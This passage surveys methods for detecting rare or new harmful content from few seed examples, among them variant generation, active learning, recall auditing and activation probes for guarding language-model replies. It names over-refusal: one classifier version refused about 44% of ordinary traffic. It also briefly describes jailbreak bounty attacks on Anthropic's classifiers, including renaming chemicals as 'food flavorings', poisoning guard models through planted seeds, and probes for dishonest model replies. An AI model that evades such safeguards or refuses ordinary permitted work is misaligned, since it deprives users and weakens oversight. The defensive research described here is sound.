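The models in RapidResponseBench date from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages may not hold for current models and attacks. Sangfor's system provides more recent evidence, though it starts from at least 30 examples of a new threat instead of one. Its developers, Ming and colleagues, report that it adapts to a threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. They also report that in the two months after its introduction in April 2026, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over.

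The system generates examples differently for new forms and new subjects. For a new form, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples. The system then applies some of these rules to plain requests from a pool that covers ten categories of harm and also includes harmless requests. If s is a plain request and o₁ to o_k are the chosen rules, the new example is

$$x=o_k(\cdots o_2(o_1(s))\cdots)$$

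and it keeps the label of s. This spreads the new form over all ten categories, even if the first examples covered only one. Because harmless requests go through the same rules, the guard model cannot treat the unusual form itself as a sign of harm.

For a new subject, the language models imitate the examples and vary the details, for example the gambling game involved. The harmless examples are all about that subject too, such as texts that discourage gambling, so they are much harder to tell apart from harmful ones than the everyday prompts in RapidResponseBench are.

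Another recent guard model, described in *DARWIN* (2026), trains continuously on newly generated attacks and catches an average of 95.0% of the unsafe texts in nine benchmarks. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that automatic generation also creates a new risk, because attackers who plant examples among the seeds can corrupt a guard model trained on the variants generated from them.

### Generating harmful posts

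Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCraft*, used variant generation to train classifiers for social-media posts. Their method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists what makes the seed posts harmful, including their themes and the groups they attack.
2. It writes new posts based on a random tenth of the seeds, with randomly chosen instructions about tone, swearing, irony, country and year.
3. It writes text to go before or after some of the posts, to give them context.
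4. It grades the results, rewrites the best tenth on other themes from its list and adds them to the seeds.
5. The process repeats until there are about 1,000 posts.

This seed-expansion loop generates new seeds instead of finding them. Errors could build up because GPT-4 grades its own output, whereas Pinterest's raters checked each batch of searches before it went back into the loop.

Hui and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, on the results and tested it on four collections of tweets. The table gives F1, averaged over harmful and harmless tweets. In simple generation, GPT-4 writes new posts from randomly chosen seeds without the other steps.

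| Training data | Hate and insults (AHSD) | 2020 US election (HTPO) | Hate and insults (HASOC) | Sexism (CMS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human labels | 86.0 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 85.2 |
| Simple generation, 200 seeds | 63.2 | 59.2 | 32.6 | 63.8 |
| ToxiCraft, 50 seeds | 62.4 | 40.6 | 15.2 | 53.2 |
| ToxiCraft, 100 seeds | 74.7 | 47.8 | 27.3 | 75.6 |
| ToxiCraft, 150 seeds | 85.5 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 86.0 |
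| ToxiCraft, 200 seeds | 89.0 | 70.3 | 58.9 | 86.3 |

With 200 seeds, ToxiCraft slightly beat the full set of human labels on three of the four collections, but with 50 seeds it did much worse. On the election tweets and HASOC, the 50-seed classifier scored lower than calling every tweet harmless, which would score about 47 and 44 respectively. Its HASOC score of 15.2 is also below the roughly 18 that flagging every tweet would score. Hui and colleagues do not explain this, which makes the results for small numbers of seeds hard to trust.

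The high scores may also be inflated. Hui and colleagues say they cannot rule out data leakage for AHSD, which dates from 2017. If GPT-4 was trained on those tweets, it could partly be reproducing them. Some of the comparison scores come from an earlier publication, so they may have been obtained under different conditions.

The choice of generator mattered much more here than in RapidResponseBench. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with one of three smaller models, F1 on AHSD with 200 seeds fell from 89.0 to between 34.1 and 62.5. The smaller models succeeded in 22% to 32% of their attempts to write a post, compared with 78% for GPT-4. GPT-4 succeeded only 52% of the time with election tweets, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with politics.

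### Training without any real violations

In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) of Meta went further and trained a classifier without any real examples of the violation. They wanted to find misleading advertisements, which link to pages that do not match what the advertisements promise.

The system has two main models. One summarizes the advertisement and the linked page, and the other uses the summaries to decide whether they break the policy. The second model takes only text as input, so training examples are easy to create. A generator takes an honest advertisement and writes a false summary of the linked page that contradicts the advertisement's promises.

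| Training | F1 for misleading ads | F1 for honest ads |
|---|---|---|
| None (one model judges the ad directly) | 91.78 | 64.14 |
| Real honest ads, generated violations | 93.58 | 78.21 |
| Real examples of both, plus generated ones | 93.73 | 79.25 |

For misleading advertisements, the classifier trained without real violations nearly matched the one trained on everything, but the untrained model was less than two points behind. The reported precision and recall imply that about 77% of the weighted test set was misleading, so calling every advertisement misleading would give an F1 of about 87.

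The scores for honest advertisements are more informative. Full training raised F1 by 15.1 points, and training without real violations raised it by 14.1, 93% as much. The generated violations were a good substitute for real ones in this test.

However, the conditions were favourable. Meta had a written policy and many real, honest advertisements, and the untrained model already caught 97% of the misleading ones. The program only had to make two summaries disagree to generate a violation. Generating examples of a harm that the generator cannot already recognise would be harder. The test also used only one internal dataset of advertisements, so it is weak evidence about text written by a language model.

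### When variants copy the surface of the seeds

Generated examples can all resemble the seeds and miss other forms of the same harm. If p_j is the share of real cases that take form j, and r_j is the share of those that the classifier catches, its overall recall is

$$R=\sum_j p_j\,r_j$$

Suppose that 60% of scam messages claim to come from a bank and that all the seeds are bank messages. A classifier trained on their variants catches 95% of the bank messages and 30% of the others, so its recall is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. Training on another thousand bank messages could raise recall to at most 0.72. If adding a few seeds of other kinds raised the 30% to 80%, recall would be 0.89. A test set generated from the original seeds would contain only bank messages, so measured recall would be 0.95 and the problem would go unnoticed.

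ToxiCraft's random instructions about tone, country and so on are meant to add variety. Without them, F1 on AHSD fell from 89.0 to 85.2 when the seeds also came from AHSD. When Hui and colleagues used AHSD seeds but tested on HASOC, removing the instructions lowered F1 from 67.3 to 49.5. This suggests that variety matters most when the texts to be classified differ from the seeds. However, the same small model reached only 58.2 with HASOC's own human labels, so the 67.3 is surprising and needs to be replicated.

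More detailed instructions can also make the generated examples more varied. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes Astroware's guard model for prompts. Its training data is generated from written rules instead of seeds, an approach borrowed from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The developers argue that a broad instruction, such as "write requests about cyberattacks", keeps producing the same few typical requests, so the generated data can be only as complete as the list of topics. Their list has 2,940 subcategories, while by their count earlier open guard models have roughly 9 to 14 categories.

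The smaller of the two HaloGuard models had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. But HaloGuard differs from its rivals in many other ways, so this score does not show how much the detailed list helped. The model's largest leads, 7.9 and 7.0 points, were on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, whose training prompts had been used as style examples for the generated prompts.

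A detailed list is also difficult to write for a new harm. Someone with five examples may not know what the subcategories are.

HaloGuard's developers also found that generated prompts tend to be too clean, with regular grammar and unusually explicit requests. A classifier can learn to recognise this style instead of the harm. To prevent this, the developers had the generator imitate the length and tone of real prompts. They also paired harmful subcategories with harmless ones that use the same vocabulary, such as requests about committing arson with questions about fire investigation.

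Translation created a similar problem. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well, but the smaller model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages, compared with 22.1% in English. They attribute this to limited training data in those languages, partly because the translating models refused to translate some harmful prompts.

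## Checking the candidates and measuring what was missed

Most of the text that a detector checks in regular use is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a company's model writes 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of outputs that are harmful before any filtering, is 0.01%. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate) would flag 90 harmful outputs and 9,999 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged outputs for each harmful one they find.

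With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f, the general formula is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

| False-positive rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Even with perfect recall on the 100 harmful outputs, the detector in the top row would still have a precision of only 1%. The same detector would have a precision of 98% on the Reddit and Gab posts used to test LGDE, because 35.4% of those were hateful. Precision measured on a test set rich in harmful text therefore does not apply to live traffic.

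### How many lexicon matches are hate speech

Word lists can have low precision. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online list of hate terms. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech by a majority of their workers, and 1.3% by all of them.

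*A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists the share as 6%. Davidson and colleagues cite 11.6% for comparison, from an earlier Twitter study by Burnap and Williams. They think their own figure is lower because they defined hate speech more strictly.

The list's precision depends heavily on what counts as harmful. A majority judged another 76% of the tweets offensive but not hateful, so the list would be about 81% precise for a platform that banned all offensive language. Some of the remaining matches came from terms like "charlie" and "bird", which people rarely use as slurs.

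### Why recall is hard to know

Reviewers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged outputs. To estimate recall, they also need to know how many harmful outputs the detector missed. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, 989,911 outputs are unflagged and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who reads 3,000 unflagged outputs at random has a 97% chance of finding none of the harmful ones.

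Finding nothing rules out very little. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is about (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%, which allows for roughly 990 missed outputs. Since the detector caught 90, its recall could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. To show with the same confidence that the detector missed no more than about 10, the auditor would have to read about 250,000 outputs without finding a miss.

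Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, examined this problem for document searches, such as those that lawyers run before a trial. The usual estimate takes a random sample from the retrieved documents and another from the rest, then scales up the number of relevant documents in each:

$$\widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{\hat R_1}{\hat R_1+\hat R_0},\qquad \hat R_i=N_i\,\frac{r_i}{n_i}$$

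Here N is the number of documents in a group, n is the number sampled, and r is the number of relevant ones in the sample. The subscript 1 stands for retrieved documents and 0 for the others.

In Webber's example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it leaves behind, so true recall is 0.25. If the auditor samples 100 documents from each group, the sample of unretrieved documents contains three relevant ones on average. But if it contains only one, the recall estimate is about 0.5, and if it contains none, the estimate is 1. Over all possible samples, the estimate averages 0.31.

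Small samples tend to make a search look better than it is, and Webber notes that this gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to keep samples small. A range of plausible values is more informative than a single estimate because it shows how little a small sample can establish.

#### Sampling the suspicious items more often

An audit finds more violations if it favours items that look risky. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Pinterest is more likely to sample a post that has more views or a higher risk score from an existing safety model. To correct for the uneven selection, it gives each sampled post a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a post with a 1-in-10 chance counts as 10 posts.

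In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. In a simulation, making the risk scores much less accurate introduced almost no bias but widened the uncertainty range by 63%. This matters for a new harm because an existing safety model may give it low scores. The audit would then seldom select an example of the harm, and each one it did select could count as thousands in the estimate.

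A language model labels most of Pinterest's samples, and its mistakes also affect the result. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports are false. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with a formula from medical screening:

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_L-f}{r-f}$$

where θ is the true share of violations, θ_L is the share that the labeller reports, and r and f are its recall and false-positive rate. In the million-output example, the detector flags 1.0089% of outputs, and the formula correctly gives a true share of 0.01%, or 100 outputs. But suppose the false-positive rate were really 1.01% and the company still believed it was 1%. The formula would then give about 212 harmful outputs, more than twice the true number. For very rare harms, the correction needs a more accurate false-positive rate than most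 teams could measure.

### Choosing what people label next

People can label only a tiny part of the traffic, so it matters which items they label. In active learning, a classifier trained on the labels so far helps choose the next items, people label them, and the classifier is trained again.

Markov and colleagues used active learning to build OpenAI's moderation classifier. The program first draws a large random sample of text from OpenAI's service and scores it with the current classifier. It then selects items for labelling in three ways:

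- at random, so that some of the training data resembles ordinary traffic;
- from items that score above a threshold for some category of harm;
- from items that score close to 0.5, about which the classifier is least certain.

Finally, the program adjusts the mix so that items with the same kind of metadata do not dominate.

To measure the benefit, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the program scored 500,000 texts from the service and chose about 2,000 for labelling. They ran the same procedure with purely random selection for comparison.

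| Category | Share of random selection | Share with active learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |
| Very graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 times |

If these shares cover all three rounds, reviewers found about 40 hateful threats with active learning and two without it. The 22-fold gain is therefore rough, but the gain was at least tenfold in all eight categories. Markov and colleagues report that the classifier also improved more with active learning in every category, and that in the rarest ones the improvement was up to 10 times the random version's score.

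#### When active learning repeats the bias of the seeds

Two of OpenAI's three selection methods rely on the classifier's own scores, which could be a problem if the seeds cover only part of a harm. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested this on 39,565 social-media comments. The classifier had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training comments. It started with 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 other comments. Over ten rounds, each method chose another 1,000 comments for labelling.

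Having people label the comments the classifier was least certain about, those scored near 0.5, did worse than having them label comments chosen at random. The classifier confidently scored hate speech against Jews or Christians as harmless, so people rarely got to label it.

Discriminative active learning was the best method for finding the groups omitted from the seeds. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments that look least like the labelled ones. Of the 101 hateful comments it selected, 94 were about the omitted groups.

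| How comments were chosen | F1 | Recall for hate against Muslims | Recall for hate against other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.13 | 49% | 17% |
| Least certain | 0.06 | 10% | 2% |
| Least like the labelled comments | 0.16 | 53% | 55% |

F1 barely reflects this. The best F1 of the nine methods tested was 0.18, and neither random selection nor discriminative active learning was significantly worse. Yet discriminative active learning had more than three times the recall of random selection for the omitted groups. A team would not normally see this difference, because measuring it requires labels for groups the team did not know were missing.

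The results are less worrying for categories that are easy to recognise. In a similar test on news articles, with seeds about world news but not sport, every active method found 86% to 91% of the sports articles. Real seeds are also likely to be less one-sided than 50 comments about a single group. On the hate-speech comments, though, every method had precision below 0.2, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms.

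OpenAI's random selection offers some protection, since it does not depend on the scores. But even 2,000 random items would probably not include a harm that occurs once in 10,000 items.

### Learning from known cases and unlabelled text

After expansion, a team has some confirmed harmful texts and many unchecked ones. Treating all the unchecked texts as harmless teaches a classifier that the undiscovered harmful ones are harmless too. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows how to correct for this under one assumption.

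Let y = 1 mean that a text x is harmful, and s = 1 that it is among the confirmed cases. A classifier trained to separate confirmed cases from unchecked text estimates p(s = 1 | x), the probability that a text like x is a confirmed case. If every harmful text has the same chance c of being among them, then

$$p(s=1\mid x)=p(y=1\mid x)\,c\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{p(s=1\mid x)}{c}$$

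To estimate c, the team sets aside some confirmed cases during training and averages the classifier's scores for them. If c is 0.2, a text that scores 0.12 has a 60% chance of being harmful. The usual cut-off of 0.5 becomes 0.5c, which is 0.1 in this example.

Elkan and Noto tested the correction on a database of proteins. They had 2,453 known members of a category and 4,906 unlabelled records, in which they had previously found another 348 members by hand. The corrected classifier had an F1 of 93.1, compared with 94.7 for one trained with all the true labels. A variant reached 94.2 by entering each unlabelled record twice, as a member and as a non-member, with weights based on the estimated probability of each. This was a much easier test than searching for a new harm, because the known members were 88% of all members, and members were 38% of all records.

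The constant c is the share of all harmful texts that the team has already found, so it is also the recall of the confirmed collection. Dividing the number of confirmed cases by c estimates the total number of harmful texts, apparently without any audit of unflagged text.

Expanded seeds violate the assumption behind this correction, because a search finds only texts that resemble the seeds. Suppose there are 100 fake bank messages and 100 fake delivery messages, and the team has found 50 of the bank messages. An ideal classifier gives every bank message a score of 0.5 and every delivery message a score of 0. The estimate of c is then 0.5, which implies a total of 100 scams and a recall of 50%. The true total is 200, so recall is actually 25%. The correction also leaves the delivery messages at 0, so the classifier treats them as certainly harmless.

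Methods for biased samples need information that a team with a new harm seldom has. According to *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, existing approaches either estimate each item's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about how items were labelled. The paper proposes a more general assumption, but any such method must still assume something about the cases nobody has found.

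### Setting thresholds

A team can set its maximum false-positive rate based on how many flagged items its reviewers can read. If they can check 1,000 per million outputs, the rate has to be about 0.1% or lower, even if that means low recall. Similarly, when Pinterest writes instructions for its labelling model, it reduces false positives as far as it can while keeping recall above a minimum.

Thresholds from published tests transfer poorly, because the base rate and the vectors will differ. Tuning a method afresh takes labels, and the hate-speech test used about 42,000 labelled posts to tune LGDE. With only a few labels, reviewers can sort the candidates by score and read from the top until too few are harmful to justify the work. This doesn't require an estimate of c, because Elkan and Noto's correction doesn't change the order of the candidates.

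### Deciding when to stop

A search that no longer finds anything new may have run out only of items that resemble its seeds. Stopping the search at a known recall (the share of all harmful items it has found) requires a random sample of harmful items collected independently of the search. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) studies how to use such a sample in legal document reviews.

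A common rule is to stop as soon as the review has found the target share of the sample. With ten sample documents and a target of 80%, the review stops when it finds the eighth. This is too early on average, because in a large collection the expected recall when a review finds the j-th of r sample documents is j/(r + 1), which here is 8/11, or 73%. The rule that Lewis and colleagues propose stops the review at the ninth document, where the expected recall is 82%.

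With an average recall of 82%, many reviews still fall below the 80% target. To be 95% confident of reaching that target, a team would need at least 14 sample documents and would have to find all of them. A review with 80% recall would find all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). If a harm occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the team would have to read about 140,000 randomly chosen outputs to collect 14 examples.

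Rules that need less reviewing use a model to estimate the total number of harmful outputs instead. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes one that came closer to its recall targets than the other rules tested. The rule has no statistical guarantee, and a model that fails to detect part of a harm would probably leave that part out of the total. For very rare harms, it is more honest to stop when the reviewers' time runs out and report a wide range for recall.

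### Removing bad seeds

Pruning the seed list should come before expanding it, because one bad seed can bring in many bad words. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gives the example of "India", which Hatebase lists as a slur although people almost always use it harmlessly. Word vectors would place it near the names of other countries, which would then end up on the list of hate terms. Reviewers can catch such seeds by reading a random sample of texts that contain each one. Davidson and colleagues likewise recommend a small, precise list over a larger one with higher recall.

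If reviewers discover a bad seed later, they should also recheck the words that entered the list through it, since these may already have caused semantic drift. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI use a comparable rule for wrong labels. They split the training data in two, train a model on each half and use it to check the labels in the other half. People then check a random sample of the disagreements, and if more than 30% of the sampled labels are wrong, all the disputed items get new labels. Markov and colleagues do not report testing other cut-offs, so 30% is a working figure.

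Removing every imprecise seed would also remove code words such as "skypes", whose ordinary meaning is far more common on most sites. Reviewers can keep a code word on a watch list without using its neighbours to expand the search, or they can look for its neighbours only in text from the community that uses the code.

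## How the methods carry over to text written by language models

Code words such as "skypes" spread because 4chan users copied them from one another, and researchers could find similar communities through the accounts people followed. A language model has neither a community that shares its slang nor a follower graph. It usually writes fluent standard prose, its replies can run to thousands of words, and a harmful reply may contain only ordinary technical terms.

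The company that runs the model instead has the prompt that led to each reply. It can also record the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes or generates.

### Why word lists lose the most

The AI company Anthropic trains guard models from written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the rules on chemical weapons. They allow a model to explain the properties of household chemicals, but not how to purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production. Both kinds of reply use chemistry terms, so a word list grown from the harmful replies would also flag help with chemistry homework.

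How harmful a reply is often depends on how much detail it gives and whether the detail is right. Sharma and colleagues therefore grade replies against a list of the specific points that an unguarded model's answers usually contain, which a language model writes for each test question. In their main test, they counted a reply as a success for the attacker if it scored at least half as high as a typical unguarded answer.

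Even this kind of grading is unreliable. Many of the best-scoring attacks produced very long replies full of loosely related detail, or reworded the question until it was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these replies scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. People who check candidates for a seed list would face the same difficulty. They may need a chemist to judge a chemistry answer, whereas Pinterest's raters could recognise a drug search at a glance.

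Language models usually write the plain names of things, so masked-word prediction would have plenty of sentences to start from but would probably find few code words.

Text embeddings do not solve the problem of telling accurate text from inaccurate text. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested whether nearest neighbours could separate answers supported by a source passage from unsupported ones. With text embeddings, the AUC was between 0.46 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The false answers were not dangerous, but the result suggests that embeddings would also be poor at separating working instructions from useless ones.

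### Comparing passages and whole exchanges

Similarity search carries over better, but when a single vector represents a long reply, a short harmful passage may barely change it. Suppose a reply has 20 passages of equal length. Nineteen are about laboratory safety and have the vector (0, 1), and one gives dangerous instructions and has the vector (1, 0). The average is (0.05, 0.95), and its similarity to a harmful seed at (1, 0) is 0.05.

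A search can avoid this by comparing each passage x₁ to x_n with every seed s and keeping the highest similarity:

$$\text{score}=\max_{j}\ \max_{s\in S}\ \cos(x_j,s)$$

In the example, this gives 1. But more comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the search wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless passages, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags about 2% of harmless replies that contain 20 passages. The threshold for passages therefore has to be stricter than the one for short posts.

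Ronchetti measured the effect of length with kNNGuard, a case library that compares activations instead of text embeddings. It holds 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and scores a new prompt by a vote of the 13 nearest. The AUC was 0.742 on short prompts from a dataset of harmful content and 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Switching to a library of longer cases for the long prompts raised their AUC to 0.722. Scoring the prompt at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828.

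These were prompts, and their harmful topic tended to run from beginning to end. A text embedding of only the first 256 tokens also did fairly well on them, with an AUC of about 0.78, but it would miss a harmful passage in the middle of a long, otherwise harmless reply. CaseLaw's structured extracts might help find such passages, though its tests used posts and image prompts.

Some replies make sense only together with their prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who had a model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the reply may not flag such a reply as harmful.

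A case library for a chatbot should store whole exchanges, each a prompt with its reply. Including harmless cases then matters more, because the same prompt can lead to dangerous instructions or a refusal. The search can score these two exchanges as similar because they share a prompt, even though only one is harmful.

### How harmful replies differ between models

Variant generation has an advantage with model-written text, since its training examples also come from a language model. The regular grammar that made HaloGuard's generated prompts unrealistic is less of a problem when a model also wrote the text being checked. But one model's harmful replies may not resemble another's.

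In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,539 harmful texts from 23 models in 13 families. They sorted harms into 15 categories, such as fraud and privacy, with 57 subcategories. The models worked as software agents and wrote the texts as test cases for content classifiers, without any harmful examples to imitate. All 23 models wrote texts for one subcategory from each category, and nine wrote texts for all 57.

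Ma and colleagues scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1 by averaging an automatic grade with the share of comparisons its texts won against those of other models. Every model produced harmful texts in all 15 categories, and overall scores ranged from about 0.40 to 0.70. Scores for individual models varied widely between categories. For example, GLM-5.1 scored 0.91 on financial scams and 0.47 on dehumanising language, and Grok-4.1-Fast scored 0.87 on help with jailbreaks and 0.35 on copyright.

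The form of the harm also varied between models. For harassment, DeepSeek tended to write step-by-step guides, Grok used explicit insults and Kimi invented realistic personal details. Five seeds from one of these models could therefore represent the others' harmful output poorly. Replies from related models were more alike, and so were those from DeepSeek, GLM-5.1 and Kimi 2.6, although different companies make them.

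No model covered more than half of the topic clusters that Ma and colleagues found across all models, so a classifier trained on variants from a single generator could miss many topics. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote over 5,000 texts on one kind of hate speech, new topics became rare after about 3,000, and later texts mostly recombined earlier themes.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash could write about more topics than the collection covered. GPT-5.5 suggested 100 missing topics, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced texts on all of them. A generator may therefore need a list of topics as well as seeds, which supports the HaloGuard developers' case for detailed subcategories.

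Ma and colleagues conclude that harmfulness and diversity grow with a model's general ability. The evidence is stronger for diversity, which had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, than for harmfulness, where the correlation of 0.35 could be due to chance.

HarmProfile does not show how often these harms occur in real use. The models wrote both the users' requests and the replies, under instructions to produce varied and unusual cases of increasing severity. The program that accepted the texts checked their format, length and duplication, but not whether they were harmful. Most of the models were small, fast or open-weight versions, and none came from Anthropic.

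### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented systems for checking a model's replies as it writes them. Sharma and colleagues create the training data in four steps:

1. People write a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests of each kind, with harmful and harmless replies.
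3. Other programs translate and reword these texts, and add known jailbreak techniques.
4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

An early version withstood an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks by people trying to win rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the system also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice.

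For an improved version, Sharma and colleagues extended the permitted list and reset the thresholds. In an automated test on chemical weapons, using jailbreak techniques absent from the training data, this version blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the classifiers increased the compute needed by 23.7%.

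Much of this protection may come from checking prompts. In a separate test on attacks from the reward programme, 14% succeeded against a model with only its usual safety training. Adding the prompt classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The reply classifier might have stopped many of the same attacks on its own, but Sharma and colleagues report no result for it alone in this comparison.

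#### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with its prompt. To save money, they later put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

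The table compares four systems. An attack counts as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious attacks found | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
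| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are large, but how the systems rank on security is less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest system. The systems also guarded different models, and the later tests used different questions and rewards.

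A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million exchanges. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system refused all of them, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes, and its precision would be 20%.

Both papers concern harms that Anthropic already knew about, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that developers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules. Someone who has found five harmful replies of a new kind could try this by writing a rule that covers them and using it to generate more examples. But the rule change that Sharma and colleagues made between experiments did not test this approach on a new harm, because it only narrowed the subject from these four kinds of weapons to chemical weapons.

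### Comparing seeds inside the model

A linear probe gives each number in the activations a weight and adds them up. If h is the list of activations for a token, w the list of weights and b a constant, the estimated probability of harm is

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where σ is the same function as in the weighted vote. Suppose w is (2, −1) and b is −1. A token with activations (2, 1) gets σ(2), or 0.88, and one with activations (0, 1) gets σ(−2), or 0.12.

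A probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations it uses. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. During training, they average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not cause a reply to be flagged as harmful. They also give more weight to the tokens with the highest scores, because a harmful reply can begin harmlessly.

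Their probe was almost as good as the small external classifier at stopping recorded attacks, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. They trained it on a large generated dataset rather than a handful of examples.

Seed expansion can use activations in a simpler way. Average the activations of the harmful seeds to get a centre ā⁺, do the same for harmless examples to get ā⁻, and score a new text a by

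$$\text{score}=\cos(a,\bar a^{+})-\cos(a,\bar a^{-})$$

If the harmful centre is (1, 0), the harmless one is (0, 1) and the new text is (4, 3), the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the text is closer to the harmful seeds. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) include this formula among the probes they test in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. The moderation method in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) also compares texts with class averages, but its distance measure accounts for how spread out the examples are.

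Vectors from one model are of little use in another. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares the weights of probes trained on replies from four model families and finds cosine similarities below 0.02. Vectors may carry over better when a model is updated within its family. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a probe trained on a base model worked about as well on two models derived from it. A team should still keep the seed texts so that it can run them through a new model and compute new vectors.

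#### Probes trained on a few examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to detect spam and, in a separate task, dishonest replies written by the language model Llama-3.3-70B.

A large supply of negative examples helped when positive ones were scarce. Compared with training on equal numbers of each, using 1,750 harmless emails raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045, and using 340 honest replies raised it by 0.055. This is useful for a company trying to detect a new kind of harm, because it has plenty of ordinary replies. The benefit almost disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples.

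Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positive examples with generated spam helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Generating enough to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the generator's style. In RapidResponseBench, which filters prompts rather than replies, about 1,000 variants per attack worked well. How many variants help seems to depend on the task and the classifier, so a team should check this on real examples.

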